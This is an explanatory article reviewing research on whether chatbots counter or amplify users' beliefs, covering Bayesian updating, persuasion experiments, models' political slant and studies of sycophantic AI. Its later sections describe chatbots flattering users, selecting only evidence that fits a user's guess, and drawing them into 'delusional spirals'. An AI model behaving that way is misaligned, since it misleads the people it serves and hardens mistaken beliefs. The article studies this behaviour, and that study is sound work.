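# Do AI systems counter or amplify what people already believe?

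## What it means for an AI to counter or amplify a belief

People now ask conversational AI systems, or chatbots, about politics, health, history and their own quarrels, and many already have an opinion when they ask. Psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists have run experiments to test how these conversations affect those opinions. Their results differ, partly because they use the same terms for different measurements.

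If a woman who firmly opposes nuclear power asks a chatbot whether her country should build new reactors, she may come away less opposed, equally opposed, or more opposed. Nuclear power is a contested topic, one on which many people hold firm opinions and have sources they trust. A rule change at the regional water board might instead be an empty information space for her, a question on which she has no settled opinion and few other sources to consult. If she asks the chatbot about that, she may simply adopt its answer as her opinion.

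An AI counters a person's opinion when it moves her back from her initial leaning, the side she favoured before the conversation (researchers call this depolarising). It amplifies her opinion when it moves her further towards that side (polarising). Neither is necessarily an improvement, because an AI that counters a correct opinion makes it less accurate.

### What can change in an opinion

"Opinion" can mean a belief or an attitude, which psychologists distinguish. *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion* (Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a belief as a subjective probability, the chance a person gives to something being true, and an attitude as an evaluation, a liking or disliking. The woman may believe there is a 90% chance that nuclear plants kill more people per unit of electricity than coal plants do, while her dislike of nuclear power is an attitude.

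The two can come apart in a conversation, and a formula that Albarracín and colleagues take from earlier work on belief shows how. Let C be a conclusion and A a premise that supports it:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C if A) + P(not A) × P(C if not A)

Suppose A is the claim about coal and C is "we should build no new reactors". She is 90% sure of A. If A is true she is 90% sure of C, and if A is false she is still 80% sure of it, because she also worries about waste and cost. Her overall confidence in C is then 0.81 + 0.08, or 89%. The chatbot shows her the mortality figures, and her confidence in A drops to 30%. Her confidence in C becomes 0.27 + 0.56, or 83%. Her confidence in the premise has fallen by 60 points and her confidence in the conclusion by 6, even though her reasoning is sound. An experiment would therefore show a large effect if it measured her belief about deaths, but a small one if it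 measured her belief about reactors.

Opinions also differ in certainty, extremity and strength. Certainty is how sure a person is, whatever the direction of the opinion. Extremity is how far the opinion lies from the midpoint of the scale. Two people can both rate nuclear power at 20 out of 100, and so be equally extreme, but differ in certainty because one has read about it for years and the other just picked a number. Attitude strength is a broader term for how firmly someone holds an opinion, which shows in certainty, the opinion's importance to the person and resistance to change. The registered report *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* also separates strength from direction: two people may both dislike something, one mildly and the other strongly.

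So a single conversation can change how certain someone is without changing the direction of their belief. If the woman goes from 90% to 60% sure of her claim about coal, she still believes it, and a yes-or-no question would show no change. She might also resist the chatbot's best argument and leave more certain than before, while still rating nuclear power at 20.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, designed an experiment around this difference. In it, 304 Americans rated a series of factual claims and debatable opinions from 0 to 100, before and after one AI reply to each. They could not choose 50, so everyone had to take a side. In 21.0% of cases, the participant switched to the AI's side. In 9.0%, the AI disagreed and the participant kept the same side but held it less strongly, while in 28.7%, the AI agreed and the participant held their view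 more strongly. Another 22.1% of ratings did not change, and 19.3% moved away from the AI's position. Counting only the people who changed sides would have missed the views that weakened or strengthened, which together make up more than a third of the cases.

Those shares depend a good deal on the study's design. Wu and colleagues had the AI support the participant's view in half of the opinion trials. In the factual trials, where the AI's answer was always correct, it matched the participant's view 63.3% of the time. If the AI had agreed less often, fewer people would have had the chance to harden their views. Some of the movement against the AI came from participants misreading its position. When the cases were sorted by which side participants thought the AI was on, that share fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. The slider also mixes two of the quantities above, because distance from 50 shows certainty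 about a factual claim, but for an opinion it shows how much the person agrees, which is nearer to extremity.

### How far a firm opinion ought to move

The same experiment found that people who began with firmer views changed them less, which is partly a result of arithmetic rather than stubbornness.

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* includes a version that uses odds, and this is the easiest one to work with:

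posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior and posterior odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before and after the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a chatbot produces evidence that is four times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true, a likelihood ratio of 1/4. For someone who thought the claim 50% likely, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, or 20%. For someone who thought it 95% likely, they fall from 19:1 to 19:4, or about 83%. Both people treated the evidence identically, cutting their odds to a quarter, but the first dropped 30 percentage points and the second 12. A second independent piece of evidence of the same weight would take the firm believer to about 54%, and a third to about 23%.

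The rule therefore predicts that a firm believer will move fewer points, so a smaller move can't show on its own that the person refused to listen. To show that, a researcher would have to find that the person moved less than the evidence warrants, which requires knowing how strong the evidence was. This is even harder with attitudes, because no theorem determines how much anyone should dislike nuclear power.

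The likelihood ratio also depends on the source. If the woman thinks the chatbot would defend nuclear power whatever the facts were, the ratio is 1 and its defence should not change her confidence. (People also discount advice for reasons that have little to do with Bayes.) Likewise, a chatbot that agrees with everybody gives her no evidence that she is right. But if she mistakenly thinks its agreement is four times as likely when she is right as when she is wrong, her confidence rises from 95% to almost 99%. The same mistake raises an unsure person's confidence from 50% to 80%, a much larger change in percentage points.

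### Motivated reasoning and the backfire effect

Motivated reasoning is reasoning toward a conclusion that a person already wants, usually to protect a group identity or an existing belief. In terms of odds, the person distorts the likelihood ratio by accepting a weak study that suits her and looking for flaws in a strong one that doesn't. This is hard to detect, because a person with good grounds for her view will also reasonably suspect a source that contradicts it. Not every kind of strong attitude leads to motivated reasoning. *Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* (1995), a psychology paper, found that commitment to a position went with selective judgement and polarisation. Attitudes closely tied to a person's self-image, values and knowledge went with more searching for information and less selective thinking about it, but also with more selective memory. These are correlations,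 but they are evidence against assuming that everyone with a strong opinion is closed to new information.

The backfire effect is the idea that a correction can strengthen the false belief it targets. It became famous through five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran in 2005 and 2006 with undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, for example about the Iraq war, and some of the articles included a passage debunking it. In two of the experiments, students whose politics inclined them to believe the claim believed it more after reading the correction, but the other three found no such effect. Journalists treated the result as a general law, a mistake Nyhan (2021) tried to correct in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political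 misperceptions*. By then, other researchers had run a large replication across many experiments and found no backfire. Nyhan and Reifler joined them for a further study, in which correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime reduced false beliefs among both his supporters and his opponents. Nyhan concludes that backfire is extremely rare in practice. Some psychologists still argue that it occurs in narrow circumstances, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that an AI will strengthen people's false beliefs by contradicting them.

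False beliefs do persist, and Nyhan offers more ordinary reasons. Corrections rarely reach the people who need them, their effects fade, and politicians and media keep repeating the version people prefer. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had returned to its earlier level. People also often accept a corrected fact but keep their opinion by reinterpreting the fact, for example by shifting the blame. Fading matters most for AI conversations, because a rating taken a minute after the chat may measure the effect at its peak.

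### Agreeing with people and persuading them

If contradiction seldom hardens opinions, agreement is the likelier culprit. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence or the situation warrants. (One cause is preference training, in which makers train a model to produce answers that human raters score highly.)

Researchers have used "sycophancy" to describe several behaviours. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, list earlier studies that measured agreement with factual errors, endorsement of the user's conduct in a quarrel, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user framed a problem. Their own measure is active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning. This is broader than the definition above because it includes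 affirming views that are correct. A result about one of these behaviours may not apply to another. For example, an AI that agrees with a user's wrong date for the Battle of Hastings may not also take his side in a quarrel with his sister.

Persuasion is the attempt to change another person's attitude. To see how it differs from sycophancy, suppose two users with opposite views ask the same chatbot the same question. A sycophantic chatbot agrees with each user, so it gives them opposite answers. A persuasive one argues for the same position with both, which means arguing against one user's view and for the other's. A chatbot can also combine the two, for example by flattering a user before trying to change her mind. An AI can even change someone's opinion without trying to, by supplying a fact the person didn't know.

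### Compared with what?

Researchers usually report a persuasion effect, which is the difference in average opinion between people who had the AI conversation and a comparison group, in points on a 0 to 100 scale. The size of the effect therefore depends on the comparison group. In a hypothetical trial, participants lean toward a claim and rate it at 70 on average, then rate it at 76 after talking to an agreeable chatbot. The other figures in this table are also hypothetical.

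| Comparison | Rating there | Apparent effect | What the difference captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people before the chat | 70 | +6 | The chat, plus anything that comes from time passing or from rating a claim twice |
| People who had no conversation | 73 | +3 | The whole conversation: its information, its tone and its agreement |
| People who talked to a neutral chatbot | 71 | +5 | Agreement, as against a balanced account |
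| People who talked to an opposing chatbot | 60 | +16 | The gap between two chatbots that pull in opposite directions |

All four numbers would be correct, and a headline could use any of them. The last is the most likely to mislead, because most of its 16 points come from the opposing chatbot lowering people's scores. The neutral chatbot is also an imperfect baseline, since it supplies arguments too and here left people scoring a little lower than those who talked to nobody.

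In one of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks of conversations about personal matters. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but did not differ significantly from people with the neutral one. If the researchers had tested only the sycophantic and challenging chatbots, they could easily have concluded that sycophancy makes people more certain, when the challenging chatbot may have been making people less certain. Wu and colleagues compared ratings from before and after but had no group without AI, so some of the smaller shifts they found may be normal variation in how people answer the same question twice.

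Averages can also hide polarisation. If half the participants lean one way and half the other, and a chatbot pushes each half five points further in the direction it already leans, the average opinion doesn't move. The persuasion effect is zero, even though the two halves are now further apart. Only a measure of each person's movement relative to their initial leaning will detect this.

It also matters which chatbot people talked to. A default assistant is a chatbot as its maker ships it, with no added instruction to persuade, agree or disagree. An instructed model is one that researchers or an operator have told to do one of those things. All three chatbots that Ibrahim and colleagues used were instructed models. This suits a study of what affirmation does to people, but it doesn't show how much affirmation an ordinary user gets. Small instructions can also matter. Wu and colleagues noticed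 that their model left out hedges such as "might" or "possibly" unless they asked for them. When they had it add hedges and keep the content the same, the average shift toward the AI's position was 10.6 points, compared with 15.6 for the unhedged version.

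## The view that AI pulls opinion toward evidence and expert consensus

Some writers expect default assistants to bring people's opinions closer to the evidence. The British philosopher Dan Williams, the former Vox journalist Dylan Matthews, and John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* all argued this in early 2026. All three begin by comparing assistants with social media, which they blame for amplifying fringe ideas and leaving people with few facts in common.

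### Converging and technocratising

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes diverging technologies, which give people more varied accounts of the world and so make their views of it less alike, from converging technologies, which make those views more alike. He counts the printing press in sixteenth-century Europe and social media today as diverging, and American network news from the 1950s to the 1990s as converging. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, and with so few competitors, no network gained much by being different.

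Matthews thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a converging technology. His main example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, although Musk had claimed that she "tried to run people over", as Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) notes. According to Matthews, the leading models from other companies give similar answers because their makers train them on much the same text. A chatbot also treats all users roughly the same until they give it some context, unlike a social media feed, which is different for every user.

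In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), Williams argues that social media took influence away from experts and editors and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He calls this effect "technocratising". He thinks social media helped populists by exposing voters to popular views that elites had kept out of the older media, not by brainwashing anyone with fake news. According to the news site Hvylya, he also sees chatbots as an accidental version of the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble the facts about a world too large for citizens to know at first hand.

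In his column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (28 March 2026), Burn-Murdoch expects chatbots to nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. The column's opening, reproduced in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), groups TikTok with the printing press and contrasts both with radio and television, which gave elites and experts a monopoly.

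The prediction that AI moves people closer to expert opinion is separate from the prediction that it moves them closer to each other. Suppose experts put the answer to a question at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and two groups average 40 and 60. If talking to a chatbot moves the first group to 44 and the second to 70, both are nearer the experts, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 26. People can also converge on a false belief, as when a state broadcaster convinces a country of a lie.

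Moving people toward moderate views also differs from moving them toward evidence or expert consensus. On a scale from "humans have no effect on the climate" to "humans cause nearly all recent warming", the scientific answer is close to one end, so a chatbot that drew everyone to the middle would make the best-informed users less accurate. Matthews's history of network news includes a case where the middle looks bad in hindsight. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble. Matthews concludes that the networks brought people together, but around a limited and slanted consensus.

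### Why a chatbot would side with the experts

This is partly due to how companies build the models. After training a model on a huge body of text, they train it further to give safe and helpful replies. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* argues that this step tends to narrow many plausible replies to one, usually the mainstream one. Many assistants also search for documents before they answer, which moves the answer towards whatever those documents support. A user therefore has to make an effort to get a chatbot to cast doubt on climate change.

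Chatbots can pull opinion toward evidence only while they have reliable sources to learn from. Vox points out that chatbots are already taking revenue from the news organisations whose reporting they summarise, and that marketers are filling online forums with plugs for their products so that chatbots will recommend them.

Williams also argues that AI companies have a financial reason to make their models accurate. They hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and a product that gives partisan or false answers is worth less and brings legal and reputational risks. A law firm will not pay for a chatbot that gets case law wrong, whereas a social network loses nothing when a conspiracy theory spreads. Vox doubts that a company could easily make its model accurate for lawyers and flattering for everyone else, because a bias added for one purpose tends to damage the model's work elsewhere.

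Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply that the way AI companies make money is changing. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks they were bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $100 million a year. The company says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel, who study polarisation at Northwestern University, worry less about advertisers changing an answer than about a company gradually designing its product to keep people talking, which rarely means challenging them. They offer an analogy with Facebook, not evidence that ChatGPT's answers have changed. But the commercial argument has a weakness even without advertising, because someone who asks about immigration may never learn that the answer was wrong, and may have liked it, whereas a law firm finds out when a citation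 is false.

The remaining reasons concern the conversation itself. A chatbot will answer any number of follow-up questions, at the user's own level, without getting irritated or condescending. It isn't a rival for status, and the conversation is usually private, so a person can concede a point without embarrassment. Vox cites a 2024 experiment in which people who believed conspiracy theories revised those beliefs after debating a chatbot.

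Grok's replies on X appear in public, often in the middle of an argument, so privacy can't explain any success they have. Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million requests that X users made in 2025 for Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a claim. The two chatbots agreed with each other in most cases, strongly disagreed in only a small fraction, and moved users towards their conclusions. The version of Grok that software developers use also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but that isn't the version that replies to people on X.

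Brady and Finkel make another objection that is harder to answer. They say the encouraging experiments, including those on conspiracy theories, used chatbots that researchers had designed to challenge people's views with evidence. The optimists' claim is about default assistants, not ones instructed to do this.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

Burn-Murdoch tried to test that claim, but with simulated users. According to a critical article in UnHerd by the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch (2026), Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users and gave half of them opinions based on survey data. Burn-Murdoch's column draws on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. The simulated users then discussed a range of political subjects with the mainstream chatbots. Burn-Murdoch rated ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right,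 so the direction of the pull depended on the chatbot.

To estimate how far a user would move, he averaged the user's opening position with the chatbot's response, giving the user a weight of 80% and the chatbot 20%:

new opinion = 0.8 × opening opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Suppose two users start at 10 and 90 on a left-right scale, and each moves a fifth of the way toward the position the chatbot takes with them. If the chatbot takes a position of 60 with both, they end at 20 and 84, and the gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 80 points to 64. The gap would shrink by the same amount wherever the chatbot stood, as long as it took the same position with both users. If the chatbot echoed each user's own position, neither would move. If it took a position of 95 with the second user, that user would end at 91, slightly more extreme than before.

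The simulation can therefore show what positions chatbots take and whether they change them to suit the user. It cannot show that people move towards those positions, because the formula assumes that they do. Burn-Murdoch justified the weighting by citing a study in *Science*, but Rosen-Birch says the study does not support it. The study tested models that were instructed to persuade, and it did not find that users shift by a standard 20% towards whatever a chatbot favours.

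Rosen-Birch's two other objections seem weaker. The first is that one language model's response to another is a poor guide to human persuasion. That is true, but by his own account the formula uses only the user's opening position, so the simulated user's response to the argument doesn't affect the result. The second is that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy. Giving opinions to only half the users allows a partial check, since a sycophantic chatbot should answer the two halves differently. But the check would probably miss agreement that builds up over long use, as a chatbot adapts to what a particular person likes to hear.

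### Real people and default assistants

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports a test with 4,088 American participants. Its standard for telling good influence from bad on questions with no agreed answer comes from deliberative polling, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in the average answer is an estimate of how the public's views would change if people had the time and information to consider the matter properly.

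*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt and colleagues, uses 65 proposals from four such polls, held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals include cash grants of $1,000 a month for every adult, new nuclear plants, and a rule that chatbots should be inoffensive by default. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 12 topics and one of six models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. They did not instruct the models to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average. The rest formed a comparison group and talked to it about travel.

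About 44% of participants who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average participant's rating moved by 0.94 points on general political questions and 1.30 points on questions about AI. These averages count movement in either direction, so they are larger than the shift in average opinion and include some of the ordinary variation in people's answers.

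The main result is a positive correlation, across proposals, between the average shift after the chatbot conversations and the average shift in the original deliberative poll. It appeared both on general politics (p = 0.02) and on AI policy (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about twice in a hundred tries. The pattern held within groups defined by party and by initial attitude, and there was no significant correlation among people who had talked about travel. A short talk with an ordinary chatbot therefore tends to move people in the same direction as a long deliberation among citizens, which is about the most direct support Williams's argument has.

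A low p-value makes it unlikely that the link is a fluke, but it doesn't mean that the two sets of shifts match closely or agree on any particular proposal. Deliberative polls also don't establish which opinions are correct. Experts choose the briefing materials, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and a chatbot could be right where the poll was wrong. Half of the topics concerned chatbots, on which many participants probably had no firm opinion. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

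The experiment did not support the prediction that people would converge. The deliberative polls had reduced the spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations, it rose by 0.11 points on general politics and 0.10 on AI. Part of this increase may not be due to the conversations, because it was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

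Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, though they could not confirm it. A simpler possibility is that deliberative polls, unlike chatbots, bring participants together with people from the other side. Either way, the experiment gives more support to the optimists' claim that AI is technocratising than to their claim that it is converging. The chatbots themselves did converge, as Matthews predicted. The six models' effects did not differ significantly on any topic after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, even though participants enjoyed some models much more than others.

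### Learning facts from a chatbot or a search engine

Unlike policy preferences, factual claims can be checked for accuracy. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether people learn true things about contested topics from chatbots in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The lead researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice.

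In the experiment that followed, 1,147 UK residents rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. Their ratings on the other two topics served as a comparison.

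Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The estimated difference between chatbots and search engines was 0.02, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided beforehand that a difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be too small to matter, and the interval extends past that range at both ends. The study therefore found no detectable difference, but it did not show that the two are equally good, because the data are consistent with chatbots teaching people anywhere from about a third less than search engines to about half more. The chatbot group finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search engine group.

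Researching these topics also moved participants towards progressive views and away from conservative ones, again by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. The shift is therefore more likely to have come from the material they found, or from how the researchers worded the statements, than from a political slant in AI.

In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This gives some support to the optimistic view, at least for people researching a factual question, but it is weaker evidence about people who want an ally in an argument.

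Neither experiment compared chatbots with social media, which is the comparison the optimists care about most. Williams could be right that a chatbot informs people better than TikTok does, even if it is no better than a search engine. To find out, researchers would have to follow people who replace social media with chatbots. The experiments also required all participants to discuss or research a topic, whereas many people never ask a chatbot about politics.

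### How moderate the models are

Burn-Murdoch's argument also depends on chatbots being politically moderate, and most earlier studies found them moderate or slightly left of centre on average. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, argue that those averages are misleading. They had 43 models respond to 1,221 US congressional bills, to Supreme Court cases, and to 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study. They placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, judges and voters, using a standard method that puts people who vote alike close together.

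Most models looked moderate overall, but a single model could stand to the left of committed Democrats on one question and to the right of committed Republicans on the next. The researchers note that many voters who look moderate may have the same mixture of strong opinions. For example, a model at 10 on abortion and 90 on policing, on a 100-point ideological scale, has the same average as a model at 50 on both. But a user who asks it about abortion gets an answer from near one end of the scale. Such a chatbot would pull its users towards the centre on some questions and well away from it on others.

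The method may exaggerate the problem. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a voter, a judge or a member of Congress. As a member of Congress, it could answer only "Yay", "Nay" or "Abstain", so a model that would lay out both sides in an ordinary conversation had little room to do so. Aldahoul and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions when they repeated the exercise without the role-playing, but most users don't ask a model for a forced vote.

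They also tested whether these positions influence people's views, in a preregistered experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. On average, the voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position. This shift came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations shifted attitudes by more than 10 points compared with conversations without such an instruction. Without the instruction, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out even the smallest one they had preregistered as meaningful.

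That result is hard to reconcile with Burn-Murdoch's formula, in which every user moves a fifth of the way towards the chatbot's position. It can be consistent with Hewitt and colleagues' finding that ordinary chatbots change people's views, because the two experiments measured different things. Aldahoul and colleagues looked only for movement towards the model's position, but a voter who learns from a chatbot how a carbon tax works may come to like the idea more or less, whatever the model's leaning. Together, the results suggest that default assistants influence people mainly through the information they supply, and that their slant matters little unless someone instructs them to argue for it.

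### Who controls the slant

The companies that own the models are best placed to give that instruction. Roper, a South African columnist who finds much of Williams's case attractive, objects that society would be exchanging media owners for AI owners who have even less interest in challenging the powerful. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) similarly argues that Burn-Murdoch's word "moderate" implies control as well as averageness, since it comes from a Latin word for "controlled", and that capitalists control most of the chatbots.

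Matthews argues that owners have less control than this suggests. Musk has strong political opinions and his own AI company, yet Grok's answers still contradict him. After an update went badly wrong in July 2025, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", a problem for any company hoping to sell it to businesses. Crude attempts to change a model's politics seem to be easy to spot and expensive.

A company or government might be able to make a chatbot defend a single policy without much reducing the model's commercial value, because it could leave the rest of the model alone. The instruction that moved voters by more than 10 points concerned only one side of one issue and required no retraining. Users would have trouble noticing such a change, because each sees only their own conversations. To detect it, outsiders would have to ask the same questions repeatedly and compare the answers over time.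 Fortune (2025) reports that a team at MIT did this during the 2024 US presidential campaign, putting 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collecting more than 16 million responses.

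## The view that agreeable AI hardens what people already believe

Brady and Finkel fear that chatbots rarely challenge anyone. Several cognitive scientists have modeled what that could do to a person's beliefs. In their models, someone who reasons perfectly well but makes a mistaken assumption about the chatbot can grow surer of a hunch without learning anything about whether it is true.

### The affirmation loop

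*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, from the United Nations University, gives the example of a man who tells a chatbot that he thinks he has found a secret pattern in stock market data. The chatbot affirms his hunch, which makes him more confident, so he makes a bolder claim in his next message. The chatbot affirms that claim too.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how quickly this can work. Suppose he starts 60% sure that the pattern is real, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to affirm a real pattern as a coincidental one, so each affirmation doubles his odds. Three affirmations raise his odds to 3, 6 and then 12 to 1, which takes his confidence from 60% to 75%, 86% and then 92%.

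But the chatbot would have agreed either way, so he should still be at 60%. He also mistakenly counted the same opinion three times. Even if the first affirmation was evidence, the next two came from the same chatbot given the same data. Counting only the first would have left him at 75%.

So far only his certainty has changed. His opinion becomes more extreme when he moves on to the bolder claim that the pattern could make him rich. Once he is 92% sure the pattern is real, he might put the chance of this at 50%. At the outset he would have put it at about a third, because it depends on the pattern being real. Three more affirmations raise his estimate from 50% to 89%.

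The same process can widen a disagreement between two people. Suppose one friend is 60% sure that a new drug works and another is 60% sure that it doesn't. Each tells the chatbot their view, and it affirms that view three times. The first friend is now 92% sure that the drug works, while the second thinks there is only an 8% chance that it does. The gap between their estimates has grown from 20 percentage points to more than 80.

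### Evidence chosen to fit a hypothesis

A chatbot can mislead people in this way even if it offers real evidence instead of just approving of what they say. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers an AI that gives people genuine examples but picks the ones that fit what they have already said.

Their argument concerns a Bayesian, a reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem exactly. She sees some initial data, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀). She then tells the AI one of these explanations, h*, and it replies with a new piece of data, d₁.

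An unbiased AI ignores h* and draws its examples from the world as it is. As they accumulate, the explanation that predicts them best pulls ahead of the others. If the true explanation is among those she is considering, her confidence in it approaches 100%. A sycophantic AI draws its examples from p(d | h*), which means that it shows her what she would expect to see if she were right. She doesn't know this, so she updates as if the examples were unbiased. Batista and Griffiths average over all the explanations she might have stated and all the examples she might have received, and they find that

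average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Averaged over many possible conversations, then, her beliefs do not change, and she gets no closer to the truth. But within a single conversation, the examples keep fitting h*, and she becomes more and more certain of it.

For example, suppose 100 people see the sequence 2-4-6. Each thinks there is a 70% chance that the rule is "numbers that go up by two" and a 30% chance that it is "any even numbers". If they state their guesses in those proportions, 70 will propose the first rule and 30 the second. The AI shows the first group sequences like 8-10-12 and the second group sequences like 2-8-14. Eventually 70 people are almost certain of the first rule and 30 of the second, whichever rule is correct. An unbiased AI would have led nearly everyone to the correct rule. The equation also relies on people stating guesses in proportion to their confidence. If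 all 100 had stated the guess they thought more likely, they would all have ended up convinced of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on a version of a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason asked people to find the rule behind 2-4-6 by proposing sequences of their own. Most people proposed sequences that fit their guess, such as 8-10-12 if they guessed "increasing even numbers". These tests seemed to confirm the guess, but the real rule was any three increasing numbers.

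In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers are even, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The 557 participants went through three rounds. In each round they saw a sequence, stated what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. There were five versions of the chatbot, and four of them gave these results:

| What the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
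|---|---|---|
| Random even-number sequences, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Whatever the default assistant chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The fifth chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. That is a higher share than with the default assistant, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments, although Batista and Griffiths don't report a direct test of the difference.

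The largest difference, between the default assistant and random sequences, is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. In one they had planned, people who saw sequences that fitted their guess did not find the rule significantly less often than people who saw contradicting ones (p = 0.14), though the two groups' confidence changed very differently. About 16% of the random-sequence group left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting sequences. This may have made the random sequences look somewhat more effective than they were, but it is probably too little to explain a fivefold difference.

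The default assistant raised people's confidence by only five points. Most of the difference in confidence comes from the random sequences, which made people doubt guesses that were usually wrong. So the default assistant mainly left mistaken guesses uncorrected, rather than strengthening people's confidence in them. This may not have been sycophancy, either. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may take a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it.

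The guesses were also only seconds old, and participants had no reason to care about them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people become sure of a new guess than about how firm opinions harden. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on political beliefs could be smaller, because those beliefs are harder to shift, or larger, because companies train their models to avoid giving offence about politics.

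### Delusional spirals in an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated whole conversations. They define delusional spiralling as becoming dangerously confident in an outlandish belief after long conversations with a chatbot.

Their simulated user starts by assigning a 50% probability to each of two answers, one of which is correct. In each round, she voices one answer as her opinion, more often the one she currently favours. The bot then reports one of several new pieces of data, and she updates her belief by Bayes' theorem. An impartial bot picks the data at random, while a sycophantic bot picks whatever will most increase her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced. The researchers vary how often the bot is sycophantic, from never (π = 0) to always (π = 1).

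The early rounds matter a great deal. If she happens to voice the wrong answer first, the bot gives her evidence for it, which makes her more likely to voice it again in the next round. She is not biased, but she wrongly believes the bot is impartial.

In the first version, the bot could mislead the user by inventing evidence. Chandra and colleagues then limited it to true statements. Spirals became rarer but were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot, even when π was only 0.1. A bot can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make. If a bot has access to nine studies in which a supplement did nothing and one in which it helped, it can truthfully describe only the one that helped. A user who thinks the bot picked that study at random will draw the wrong conclusion.

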